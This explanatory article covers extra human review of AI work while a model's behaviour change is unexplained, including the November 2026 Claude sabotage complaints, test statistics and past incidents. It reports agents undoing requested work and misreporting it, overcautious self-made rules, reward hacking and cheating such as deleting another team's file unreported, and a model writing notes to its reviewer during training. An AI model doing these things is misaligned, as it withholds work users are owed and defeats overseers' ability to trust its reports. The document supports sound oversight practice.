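# Temporary extra human review of AI work while a change in a model's behaviour is unexplained

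## What the measure is and when it is used

Extra review is human checking of AI work above an organisation's usual level. The organisation introduces it temporarily when a model it relies on seems to have changed and nobody yet knows why. A behavioural change here means a lasting shift in what a model does on the same kind of task, whatever the cause. An example is a coding assistant that for two weeks leaves out the error handling it used to include. A single odd answer does not count, because language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same request well one day and poorly the next.

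Most organisations that use AI for serious work already have people check some of it. For example, a senior engineer approves code before it joins the product, and a partner at a law firm reads a brief before it goes to court. This permanent oversight exists because models make mistakes in general. Organisations add extra review to it when they have a particular doubt about a model, and should stop the extra review once they have settled that doubt.

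Suppose a company's staff normally read one in ten of the reports its model drafts. After hearing that the model has begun to leave out figures, they read every report that goes to a client and a third of the rest. This raises the coverage, the share of outputs that a person checks. The benefit also depends on the catch rate, the share of errors in checked outputs that the reviewer finds. An escaped error is one that reaches use because nobody checked the output or the reviewer missed it. Extra review can reduce the number of escaped errors, but it does not change how many errors the model makes.

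Factories have worked this way for decades. Ford codified the 8D (eight disciplines) method in the 1980s, and suppliers across the car industry still use it. Its third step is interim containment. By then the team has described the defect but has not found the cause, so it protects the customer by quarantining suspect stock and inspecting every part instead of the usual sample. This inspection is expensive and is meant to last only until a permanent fix has been shown to work. The parallel with AI work is useful but loose. A gauge shows in seconds whether a bolt is out of tolerance, while a forty-page contract analysis can take an afternoon to read, and the reader may still miss the bad clause. A model on a vendor's servers can also change during the review, unlike a crate of bolts.

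### What a customer means by "the model"

A customer who complains that "the model" has changed is usually seeing the combined effect of several layers. The bottom layer is the model version, a large set of numbers fixed by training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are examples. The system prompt, above it, contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and may be written by the vendor, the customer or both. The serving software runs the model version on the vendor's computers, distributes the load, enforces limits on length and time, and sometimes passes a request to another model. A change in any of these layers can alter the output, which is often all the customer sees.

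Much AI work now also runs through agents, which are programs that let a model act in steps, such as reading files, running commands, checking the results and making edits, sometimes for hours. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. A long run involves hundreds of small decisions that nobody individually requested. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, makes this a central point of *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), an essay on the recent complaints about Claude. Breunig writes that vendors have built models to continue without asking because users dislike interruptions, and that the models produce more work than their users could ever review. A user who disagrees with the unannounced choices will see them as incompetence or something worse.

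Reviewers can't read everything, so extra review has to concentrate on high-impact output, meaning AI work whose errors would be very harmful, hard to reverse or hard to notice later. Code, financial analysis, legal work and security are often cited as examples. Other programmers build on a faulty function, and after a few months removing it means rewriting the code that depends on it. A wrong growth rate in a valuation can lead to a deal signed at the wrong price. A lawyer cannot fully undo a filing once the court has seen it. Security errors are perhaps the worst, because a report that misses a vulnerability reads just like a report on a system that has none, until an attacker finds the vulnerability. Work in all four fields also tends to look finished even when it contains errors, so a wrong discount factor is much harder to notice than a bad marketing slogan.

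### The reports about Claude in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, head of the start-up MagicPath, wrote on X that Claude models would "sabotage the work at every stage" when people used them for AI research. Schirano had already built an add-on, DoNotSabotage, that hands such work to Astra or Neon, models from OpenAI and Google. According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, many users in a Reddit thread said they had experienced the same thing, and most thought it was an attempt to hold back competitors.

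More complaints had followed by 27 November. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes a test by a previously sceptical developer who posts as Astropulse. The developer compared a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps with one that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000, and presented the result as confirmation of the complaints. Gemini then audited other projects at Astropulse's request and reported "active decisions" to slow the developer's tools down. Astropulse's post drew 1.2 million views.

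Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, complained about Claude's work on a product rather than on research. He wrote that Claude had silently added rules to the company's attraction model to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences, and had deliberately spoiled a second model that estimates IQ. In Pearl's reading of the timestamped record Kozloski posted, the agent appears to agree to a change, make it, then undo it without mentioning this in its report.

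Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic's communications team responded for the company, also on X, with a short reply to Schirano on 25 November and a long post two days later (28 November in Europe). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes the post's main claim: "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Arbus wrote that Claude makes mistakes, which other agents may spot, but that this is not sabotage.

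Arbus offered another explanation for many of the reports, which Anthropic calls overcaution. During a long task, the model makes rules for itself and then sticks to them too rigidly. For example, an agent might break something in a payments module in its first hour, note that it should leave the module alone, and five hours later skip a change there that the user explicitly requested. Arbus said the problem is not limited to machine learning and also occurs in Opus 5.5. Users can ask Claude to list the rules it has made and delete the ones they do not want.

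Arbus also pointed to a limit that Anthropic had announced when it launched Fable 5.2. During training, the company had held back the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. In such areas Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. According to the launch post, which Breunig quotes at length, the change did not affect ordinary machine-learning research or agentic coding, and Anthropic does not alter these abilities while serving the model. Many researchers did not take this on trust, because Anthropic had placed hidden limits on an earlier model in June, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

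### How far the evidence goes

The complaints are weak evidence of sabotage. As of 27 November, Breunig had seen screenshots and second-hand accounts, but no full traces (the step-by-step records of what an agent did) and no experiment that an outsider could repeat. Astropulse compared just two training runs, each under a different agent, and the agents were free to make different choices from the first step. A single badly chosen setting could produce the same gap. The audit is also weak because a rival model asked to look for slowdowns will probably find some in any large body of code. It would have been stronger evidence if Gemini had also reviewed similar code by other authors, without being told who wrote what, and found fewer problems there.

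Schirano reported that Claude, when challenged, would admit to "a mistake". Breunig replies that after a long session a model will almost always apologise to a displeased user, even for a good decision, and that anyone can check this by pretending to be angry about work that went well. An apology that comes either way is no help in telling whether anything was wrong. Breunig thinks it is still worthwhile to ask a model why it did something, because the answer may mention a stray instruction from hundreds of lines earlier, which can then be followed up in the files.

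Breunig also offers a more mundane explanation, based on running some unusual experiments with Claude. A passing remark or a question meant for later would lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without mentioning it. Written instructions to change one thing at a time mostly fixed the problem. GPT and GLM models behaved similarly, as did models with their guardrails removed, which a hidden policy at Anthropic would not easily explain.

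Kozloski's account is the most specific and is harder to dismiss. If the record is accurate, an agent undid requested work and did not report it. Anthropic would presumably classify this as overcaution, but the agent may equally have been acting on what it had learned in training about race and discrimination. Either way, the customer received work that did not match the agent's report, and a reviewer who read only the report would have approved it.

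Anthropic's account also has gaps. Arbus hedged the main explanation with "as far as we can tell" and applied it only to "some reports". The post was a message from a spokesperson, and by 28 November no formal company statement had followed. Anthropic can examine logs that outsiders cannot see, and Arbus asked users to send in their session numbers, but did not say in the post how many complaints the company had examined or what it had found. KIberblick fairly objects that Anthropic cannot rule out that the training limit affects work which users regard as ordinary machine learning. *Sabotiert Claude beim Coden?* (Schock, 2026), published on a small German smart-home site, reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic reran a critic's tests, found Claude "slightly worse", and attributed this to caution and overlooked errors. The result is hard to interpret without figures, though Douglas did concede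 that the critic had seen something.

The first outside measurement was online by 28 November. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas changed only the text that came before each task. In some sessions, the prompt contained just the task. In others, it also said that the code would become training material for a new language model, and in a third group it added that no human would review the result. There were 295 sessions, all with Opus 5.5. One task was to write kernels that compiled, computed correctly and ran faster than the standard software, PyTorch. The other was to find a bug that Du had planted in the training code of a small language model.

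In the first kernel run, on eight model architectures, the success rate fell from 0.92 with the bare task to 0.69 with the full framing. When Du repeated the test on 36 architectures, the gap shrank to 7 per cent, with a margin of error from 25 per cent worse to 11 per cent better, so there may be no effect. In the bug-finding task, all 81 sessions arrived at the same correct fix. The evidence for extra effort was stronger than the evidence for a loss of quality. Sessions with the full framing took 19 per cent more steps to find the bug, and in the first kernel run more than a third of them overran the 20-minute limit, against about one in twenty with the bare task. A model that was quietly holding back would be more likely to do less. Du suggests that the agent may spend the additional steps checking its work, but leaves the cause open.

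KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) sets out the study's limitations. The study did not test Fable 5.2, the model with the announced restriction. The bug was so easy to find that the task could hardly have revealed a difference in quality. Comments in the first kernel run's checking script mentioned the purpose of the study, and the agent could have read them. The study also included no comparison task unrelated to AI and no model from another company.

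If a model did worse work whenever it thought no one would check its output, the outputs people read would look better than the ones they skipped, and reviewers could not trust any sample. Du's third framing helps test this because it adds only the statement that no human will look. In the larger kernel run, sessions with that statement did somewhat better than sessions that read only about the new language model. The results are too noisy to settle the question, but this comparison does not suggest that the model does worse work when it expects no review.

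### When extra review fits

At the end of that week, a law firm or bank using Claude had a tentative explanation from the vendor, one small study that found more effort but no proven loss of quality, and loud complaints, mostly about a kind of work it does not do. None of this showed that the firm's contract summaries had got worse. Of the explanations on offer, overcaution would concern such a firm most, because Anthropic says the problem can appear in any long task. It is also hard to detect, because the result is typically an omission, such as a clause the agent decided not to analyse or a test it decided not to run, and a reader who sees only the finished document has to notice what is missing.

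Extra review suits this kind of situation, where the warning is too serious to ignore but too vague to act on directly, and the work cannot wait for an answer. It is much less useful when the cause is known. In November 2026, for example, a company that writes kernels for AI chips already knew why Fable 5.2 was limited at that work, because Anthropic had announced it. The limit came from the model's training and extra review could not remove it, so the company had to decide which model to use.

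Whether anyone intended the fault matters less here than it did in the argument on X, because a wrong figure in a valuation does the same harm whether it is deliberate or accidental. Intent would still affect how many errors reviewers catch. A careful reader will find a fair share of accidental errors, but deliberate ones would be placed where readers seldom look, so the catch rate would drop just when the organisation was relying on it.

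## Establishing whether the model has changed, and why

An organisation that suspects a change has to find out for itself whether the model now makes more errors on the tasks the organisation cares about, and then look for the cause. The check has five steps, starting with the easiest: save the evidence, list the organisation's own recent changes, rerun a fixed set of tasks several times, compare the results with the baseline, and try other routes to the same model. The baseline is the record of how the model performed on known tasks before the suspected change. Extra review often has to start before the check is finished, because the comparison can take days and finding the cause can take weeks.

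### Saving the evidence and listing one's own changes

For every suspect output, staff should keep the prompt, the answer, the time, the settings, the version of any agent program and the session identifier, which lets the vendor find the session in its own logs. They should also keep the model name they requested and the name the vendor returned. Old sessions are as useful as new ones because they show how the model behaved before. During the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the single steps an agent takes). According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away.

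If nobody records which model gave an answer, it is hard to work out later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how language models judge start-up pitches when only the founder's name and university vary, and repeated the test a year later. The software used in the first round, in September 2025, had not stored the name of the model that answered. Facchini had to infer it from the old program code and billing records, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far.

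A new version name is good evidence that the model has changed, but an unchanged name does not rule out a change. Some names are aliases, which the vendor points at newer models over time, while others are snapshots, which are meant to stay fixed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the alias deepseek-chat had pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Since 8 October 2026 Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash, a change it announced in its changelog. Snapshots can change too. Anthropic promises to keep a pinned model unchanged, but Facchini notes that the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. None of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined gives outsiders a way to verify which model they are getting.

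Staff should next list everything the organisation itself changed in the weeks before the first complaint. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts figures such as net debt from borrowers' quarterly reports. Besides the model, the program depends on the prompt, the required output format, the agent's tools and the search index. An edit to any of these could produce wrong figures, as could a borrower's new report layout. Staff should restore the old versions one at a time and rerun the failing tasks after each. This may take an afternoon, and it could avoid a month of extra review if the cause is a line that a colleague added to the prompt.

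### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

The fixed set should come from the organisation's own work and have known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 guide for researchers who use models to label data, recommends keeping such a set and rerunning it whenever the vendor, model version, numerical precision or settings change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) goes further and proposes automatic gates, which block a failing update until someone has reviewed it. A gate only catches updates that the organisation chooses to adopt, so the set also has to run on a schedule. It should include some long tasks too, because overcaution, Anthropic's explanation for many of the November reports, would hardly appear in two-minute questions.

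An organisation without a baseline can build one from its logs by sending old prompts again, word for word, and having someone grade the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Testing only tasks that went well the first time can make the model seem to have got worse. If it has always failed 2 per cent of the time, at random, about ten of 500 past successes will fail when repeated, although nothing has changed. The sample should therefore include old failures in the proportion in which they occurred.

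Running each task once is not enough to establish whether a model has changed, because current models are less consistent than one would expect from their headline scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and sampled six answers to each. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, or sixteen correct answers in total. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

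The questions in that exam were chosen to be hard for models, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading images, so the percentages do not apply to contracts or code. The inconsistency still matters, though. If a model gets each of twenty tasks right 95 per cent of the time, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one in any given run. Someone who remembers the failed task going well last month will conclude that the model has got worse.

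Repeated runs can also reveal changes that a single success would hide. Kelly and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks before it answers. Raising it from low to the maximum lifted Claude Sonnet 5.5's sixteen-in-a-row score from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent, but at either setting the models could solve nearly every family at least once.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

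Suppose the model used to make errors in 2 per cent of its outputs, and the organisation fears that the rate has doubled to 4 per cent. Statisticians usually plan for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, called the power of the test, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the outputs from before and after are unrelated samples, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 outputs.

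The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much error counts vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a rise half as large takes very roughly four times as many outputs.

That makes about 2,280 outputs to grade, or 570 hours of work at fifteen minutes each. This is manageable if a script can check the answers, as with much code, but impractical for legal memos. With only 200 outputs in each sample, the chance of detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per cent drops to about one in five, and the test reliably detects only a rise to about 8 per cent or more. An organisation that tests 200 memos and finds no significant difference has evidence against a large decline, but could easily have missed a doubling.

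Pairing can reduce the number. In a paired test the model does the same tasks before and after, and only the tasks whose result changed count. If nothing has happened to the model, tasks that have gone from right to wrong should be about as common as tasks that have gone from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, measures how lopsided the split is. The number of tasks it needs is roughly

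n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of tasks whose result changed) / (0.04 − 0.02)².

In the best case, every task that failed before still fails and another 2 per cent now fail, so the formula gives about 390 tasks. If half of the old errors were random, 1 per cent of tasks will recover by luck while 3 per cent newly fail, and the number rises to about 780. If all errors are random, tasks that failed before are no more likely than others to fail again, the share of changed results reaches nearly 6 per cent, and pairing doesn't reduce the size of each run. Pairing still halves the new work if the organisation has kept its graded baseline. Running each task several times and comparing its average error rate before and after recovers some of the advantage of pairing, because it removes much of the random variation.

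However, repeating tasks is no substitute for testing a variety of them, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Ten runs of 100 tasks are therefore not 1,000 independent tests. For example, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, with identical prompts. The model offered more money to founders from elite universities, and a year later this premium had shrunk by about a fifth. The drop was statistically significant when every request counted separately. But the requests used only 36 founder names, and once Facchini grouped them by name, the drop could have been due to chance. Only the overall pattern of nine effects, tested together, had clearly changed.

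Facchini also ran GPT-4.1 again after five weeks and found no detectable difference, which gives some idea of normal variation. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less steady, and its premium moved by more than half between the two halves of a single run. An organisation should run its fixed set twice when nothing seems wrong, to learn how much the results normally vary. It should also repeat any alarming result before acting on it, since a weekly test at the 5 per cent level will raise two or three false alarms a year.

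Refusals need to be counted separately. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, measures change as the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome differs between two versions, for example because the model now declines or hands over to a person where it used to answer. That share can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same. It can also stay the same when the model still answers every request but answers worse, so someone has to score the content as well.

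### Trying other routes to the same model

Customers can often reach the same model through the vendor's own API (the interface that lets programs call it directly), through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, or through a product such as Claude Code. If the model does badly on the fixed set in the product but not through the API, the cause is probably the product's prompts or settings. If it does badly on the vendor's own servers but not at a cloud company, a serving fault becomes more likely. During the faults of 2025, described below, one error affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, but never more than 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service.

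Routes also differ when nothing is wrong. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Most hosts also do not disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model. The organisation therefore needs a baseline for each route it plans to compare, and should look for changes over time on one route rather than differences between routes.

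### Published tests for a changed model

Researchers have built much cheaper tests that only detect whether the model behind an API has changed. The tests send a few meaningless prompts and check for shifts in the responses, without grading any work.

The most sensitive of these uses log probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this ten times. The test averages the log probabilities and compares them with the averages from ten earlier replies. It then shuffles the twenty replies between the two groups many times and counts how often chance produces as large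 a gap. The test could detect a single step of additional training, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints, meaning particular models at particular hosts, for over four months. They found an average of 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

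*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers search for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum. A model would normally give the same first token every time at this setting, but on a border input the first token varies among the tied ones. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the replies. The test uses five such prompts with three replies each.

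With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method scored 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on small open models that the researchers had deliberately altered. The best rival that also used only text scored 0.61 at the same price. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in the changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The trial covered cheap endpoints, and the method does not suit some leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which does not accept a temperature setting.

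*You've Changed* (2025) offers a cruder approach for an organisation that has only its old outputs. It compares features such as word count and the share of long words in two batches of text, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The batches must come from similar tasks, because the test will also detect a change in the work, such as lawyers moving from leases to mergers.

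These tests work best as alarms, because they can show that something has changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement. A test on the bare API will not detect a new prompt inside a product. Tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, fifteen test requests have only an 11 per cent chance of encountering it. The organisation should read its contract before running these tests regularly, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine vendors had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

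### What could have caused it

Seven explanations cover most cases. The signs in the table below are rules of thumb, and several causes can be at work at once.

| Possible cause | Typical signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Many kinds of task shift on one date, in every session | Compare returned version names; read the vendor's changelog; run a change test |
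| Changed defaults or standing prompts | Hastier, shorter or differently arranged work, often in one product only | Set the reasoning effort by hand; run the same tasks through the API |
| Serving fault | Some sessions go badly and others well; stray characters or broken syntax | Repeat in fresh sessions, at other hours and through another host |
| Safeguard that reroutes or weakens answers | Refusals or poorer answers on one subject | Log refusal reasons and notices of a switch to another model; try similar tasks on other subjects |
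| The organisation's own change | Trouble starts with an edit to a prompt, template or tool | Restore the old version and rerun |
| Harder tasks | Errors rise in daily work but not on the fixed set | Compare error rates within each type of task |
| Mistaken impression | Complaints rise but errors do not | Grade old and new outputs with the dates removed |

Harder tasks can raise a model's error rate, and this cause is easy to overlook because people give a model more difficult work as they come to trust it. If a model makes errors in 1 per cent of easy tasks and 6 per cent of hard ones, increasing the share of hard tasks from one-fifth to three-fifths doubles the overall error rate from 2 to 4 per cent, with no change in the model. Extra review may still be sensible in that case, but waiting for the vendor to fix something will not help.

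Users are most likely to think wrongly that a model has changed just after bad publicity, when they start to notice errors they would have corrected without comment a month earlier. A clean result on the fixed set supports this explanation only if the set could have caught the suspected fault. In the episodes of 2025 and spring 2026, users were right even though the vendor's own tests looked normal.

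### Three explained episodes

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two periods in which Claude got worse by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the faults of August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers the other period. A third episode, in June 2026, involved a restriction that Anthropic had introduced on purpose.

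| What happened | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | about 9 |
| Compiler fault, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | about 17 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
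| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| Hidden safeguard in Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June (announced) | 1 |

The 2025 faults were all in the serving software. The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine load balancing change on 29 August raised the share to its peak of 16 per cent two days later. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning that users sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again, so one colleague could get poor results all week while another saw nothing unusual. For the same reason, a tester who runs all the tasks in one session may be testing a single server.

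The other two faults affected how the system picked the next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other, in a compiler for Google's AI chips, sometimes discarded the most probable token. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. *Anthropic status* (2025), a post by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that the company's status page listed two issues as resolved on 9 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Customers using Opus 3 therefore could not have safely concluded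 from the 9 September notice that their model was unaffected.

In spring 2026, Claude Code and two related products had problems, but the API worked normally. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort because long thinking made the program seem frozen, and users began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced this change inside the product, so a customer who read the notice could have known the cause on the first day. The next change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Finally, Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25, which made its code worse.

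Users got the old effort setting back on 7 April, but the forgetfulness lasted until 10 April, and the word limits arrived on 16 April. A customer who tested on 12 April would have found nothing wrong, but a week later performance was worse again. The fixed test set therefore needs rerunning after every announced fix, and again a week or two later.

The June episode was resolved faster because the evidence was in a published document. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a paragraph in its 319-page system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) disclosed that the model would give weaker help with some work on building advanced AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying users. Researchers spotted the paragraph within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026)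 in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and flag fewer innocent requests.

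Testing would probably have taken far longer. Goldman reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Even a random sample of 1,140 requests would have had only a 29 per cent chance of including an affected one. But the affected requests were concentrated in one field, so a company building language models might have met the limits every day, while a bank might never have met them. On 1 July Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service after a break of almost three weeks, with the same weights and a new safety filter. Facchini cites this as a documented case of a service changing while keeping its name.

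### Why the vendor's tests missed the faults, and how long review may last

Anthropic has more data and better tools than any customer, yet it took weeks to work out what had gone wrong in 2025. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often finishes a task despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the problems looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

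In 2026 many Anthropic staff were using a different build of Claude Code from customers. The bug that lost the agent's reasoning had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and two unrelated internal experiments then made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The word limits in the prompt had gone through several weeks of internal testing without trouble. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop only after the company removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. If that means three percentage points, say from 80 to 77 per cent of tasks passed, two independent samples would need about 2,900 tasks each to detect it reliably. Few customers have a test set that large, so many real declines of this size will never show up in their own figures.

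The accidental faults lasted between four days and five weeks, so an organisation that starts extra review should plan for about a month of it and rerun its fixed set every week. The review may need to last longer, because these are only the cases in which somebody found the cause. Nobody has explained the shift in GPT-4.1 that Facchini measured, and Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, although it reverted the code there as a precaution. Extra review may therefore never end if it has to continue until someone finds the cause.

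The delays also affect finished work. In 2025 more than three weeks passed between the first misrouted request and the surge in complaints. A firm that began checking more closely on 1 September would have caught new errors, but any from August were already in its files. Extra review should therefore include high-impact output from several weeks before the first complaint, starting with whatever the firm can still correct.

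## Choosing between extra review, a rollback, another model and stopping

While it looks for the cause, the organisation has to decide how to handle current work. Besides extra review, it can return to an earlier model version, setting or prompt (a rollback), move the work to another model, narrow what its agents may do, or suspend the model for that kind of work. Most of these responses depend on a guess about the cause, and if the guess is wrong, the fault remains.

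| Response | What it assumes about the cause | Time to take effect | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review | Nothing, as long as a reader can see the errors | Hours to days | Reviewers' time, every week | Reviewers miss errors, or work piles up |
| Rollback | The fault came with a change that the organisation can reverse | Minutes for a prompt, hours for a model version | Newer abilities and fixes | The fault lies in the serving software |
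| Another model | The fault belongs to one model or vendor | Hours if staff have tested the replacement, otherwise weeks | Testing and new prompts | The new model makes errors that nobody knows yet |
| Narrower permissions | The harm comes from what an agent does, not from what it writes | Minutes to hours | People must approve or do more steps themselves | Wrong text and figures still get through |
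| Suspension | Nothing | Minutes | The work stops, or people do it by hand | Deadlines slip, and staff may turn to unapproved tools |

### Extra review and rollback

With extra review, the suspect model stays in use, so reviewers continue to collect examples of what goes wrong, which helps the search for the cause. Review comes too late if an agent acts before anyone reads the result. It can also fail when several agents share their work, because the other agents may copy what a reviewer has rejected.

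*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A human reviewer's rejection may work no better than the AI's if other agents can still read the rejected solution. A reviewer who rejects an agent's work should therefore remove it from the shared record as well as from the product.

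A rollback is the best response when the organisation made the change itself. Restoring last month's prompt takes minutes, and rerunning the failing tasks then shows whether the prompt caused the failures. Going back to an older version of the vendor's model is less reliable. In spring 2026, Claude Code customers could undo the first of three faults by raising the reasoning effort, but an older model would probably not have helped with the other two, because both were in the program around the model. During the serving faults of 2025, a rollback could have made matters worse, because a customer who switched from a newer Claude model back to Opus 3 in early September would have moved to a model with its own fault.

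Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback under much better conditions than a customer usually has. In February 2026 the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then still in training, had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers in order to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a saved copy that did not yet have these habits, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn them again. A customer can seldom do this, because it may not know when the problem began, the vendor may have retired the version it wants, and it cannot remove the cause from the vendor's systems. Staff should at least run the fixed test set on an older version before relying on it.

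### How far another model would help

Switching to another model replaces errors that staff have learned to recognise with errors they have not seen, and prompts written for one model may work badly on another. Staff therefore need to do extra review in the first weeks after a switch too, so switching saves little reviewing time at first.

The choice of model can still greatly affect how often an agent cheats. The safety company Gray Swan published its first public comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models cheat while working as agents on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one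 scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
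| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

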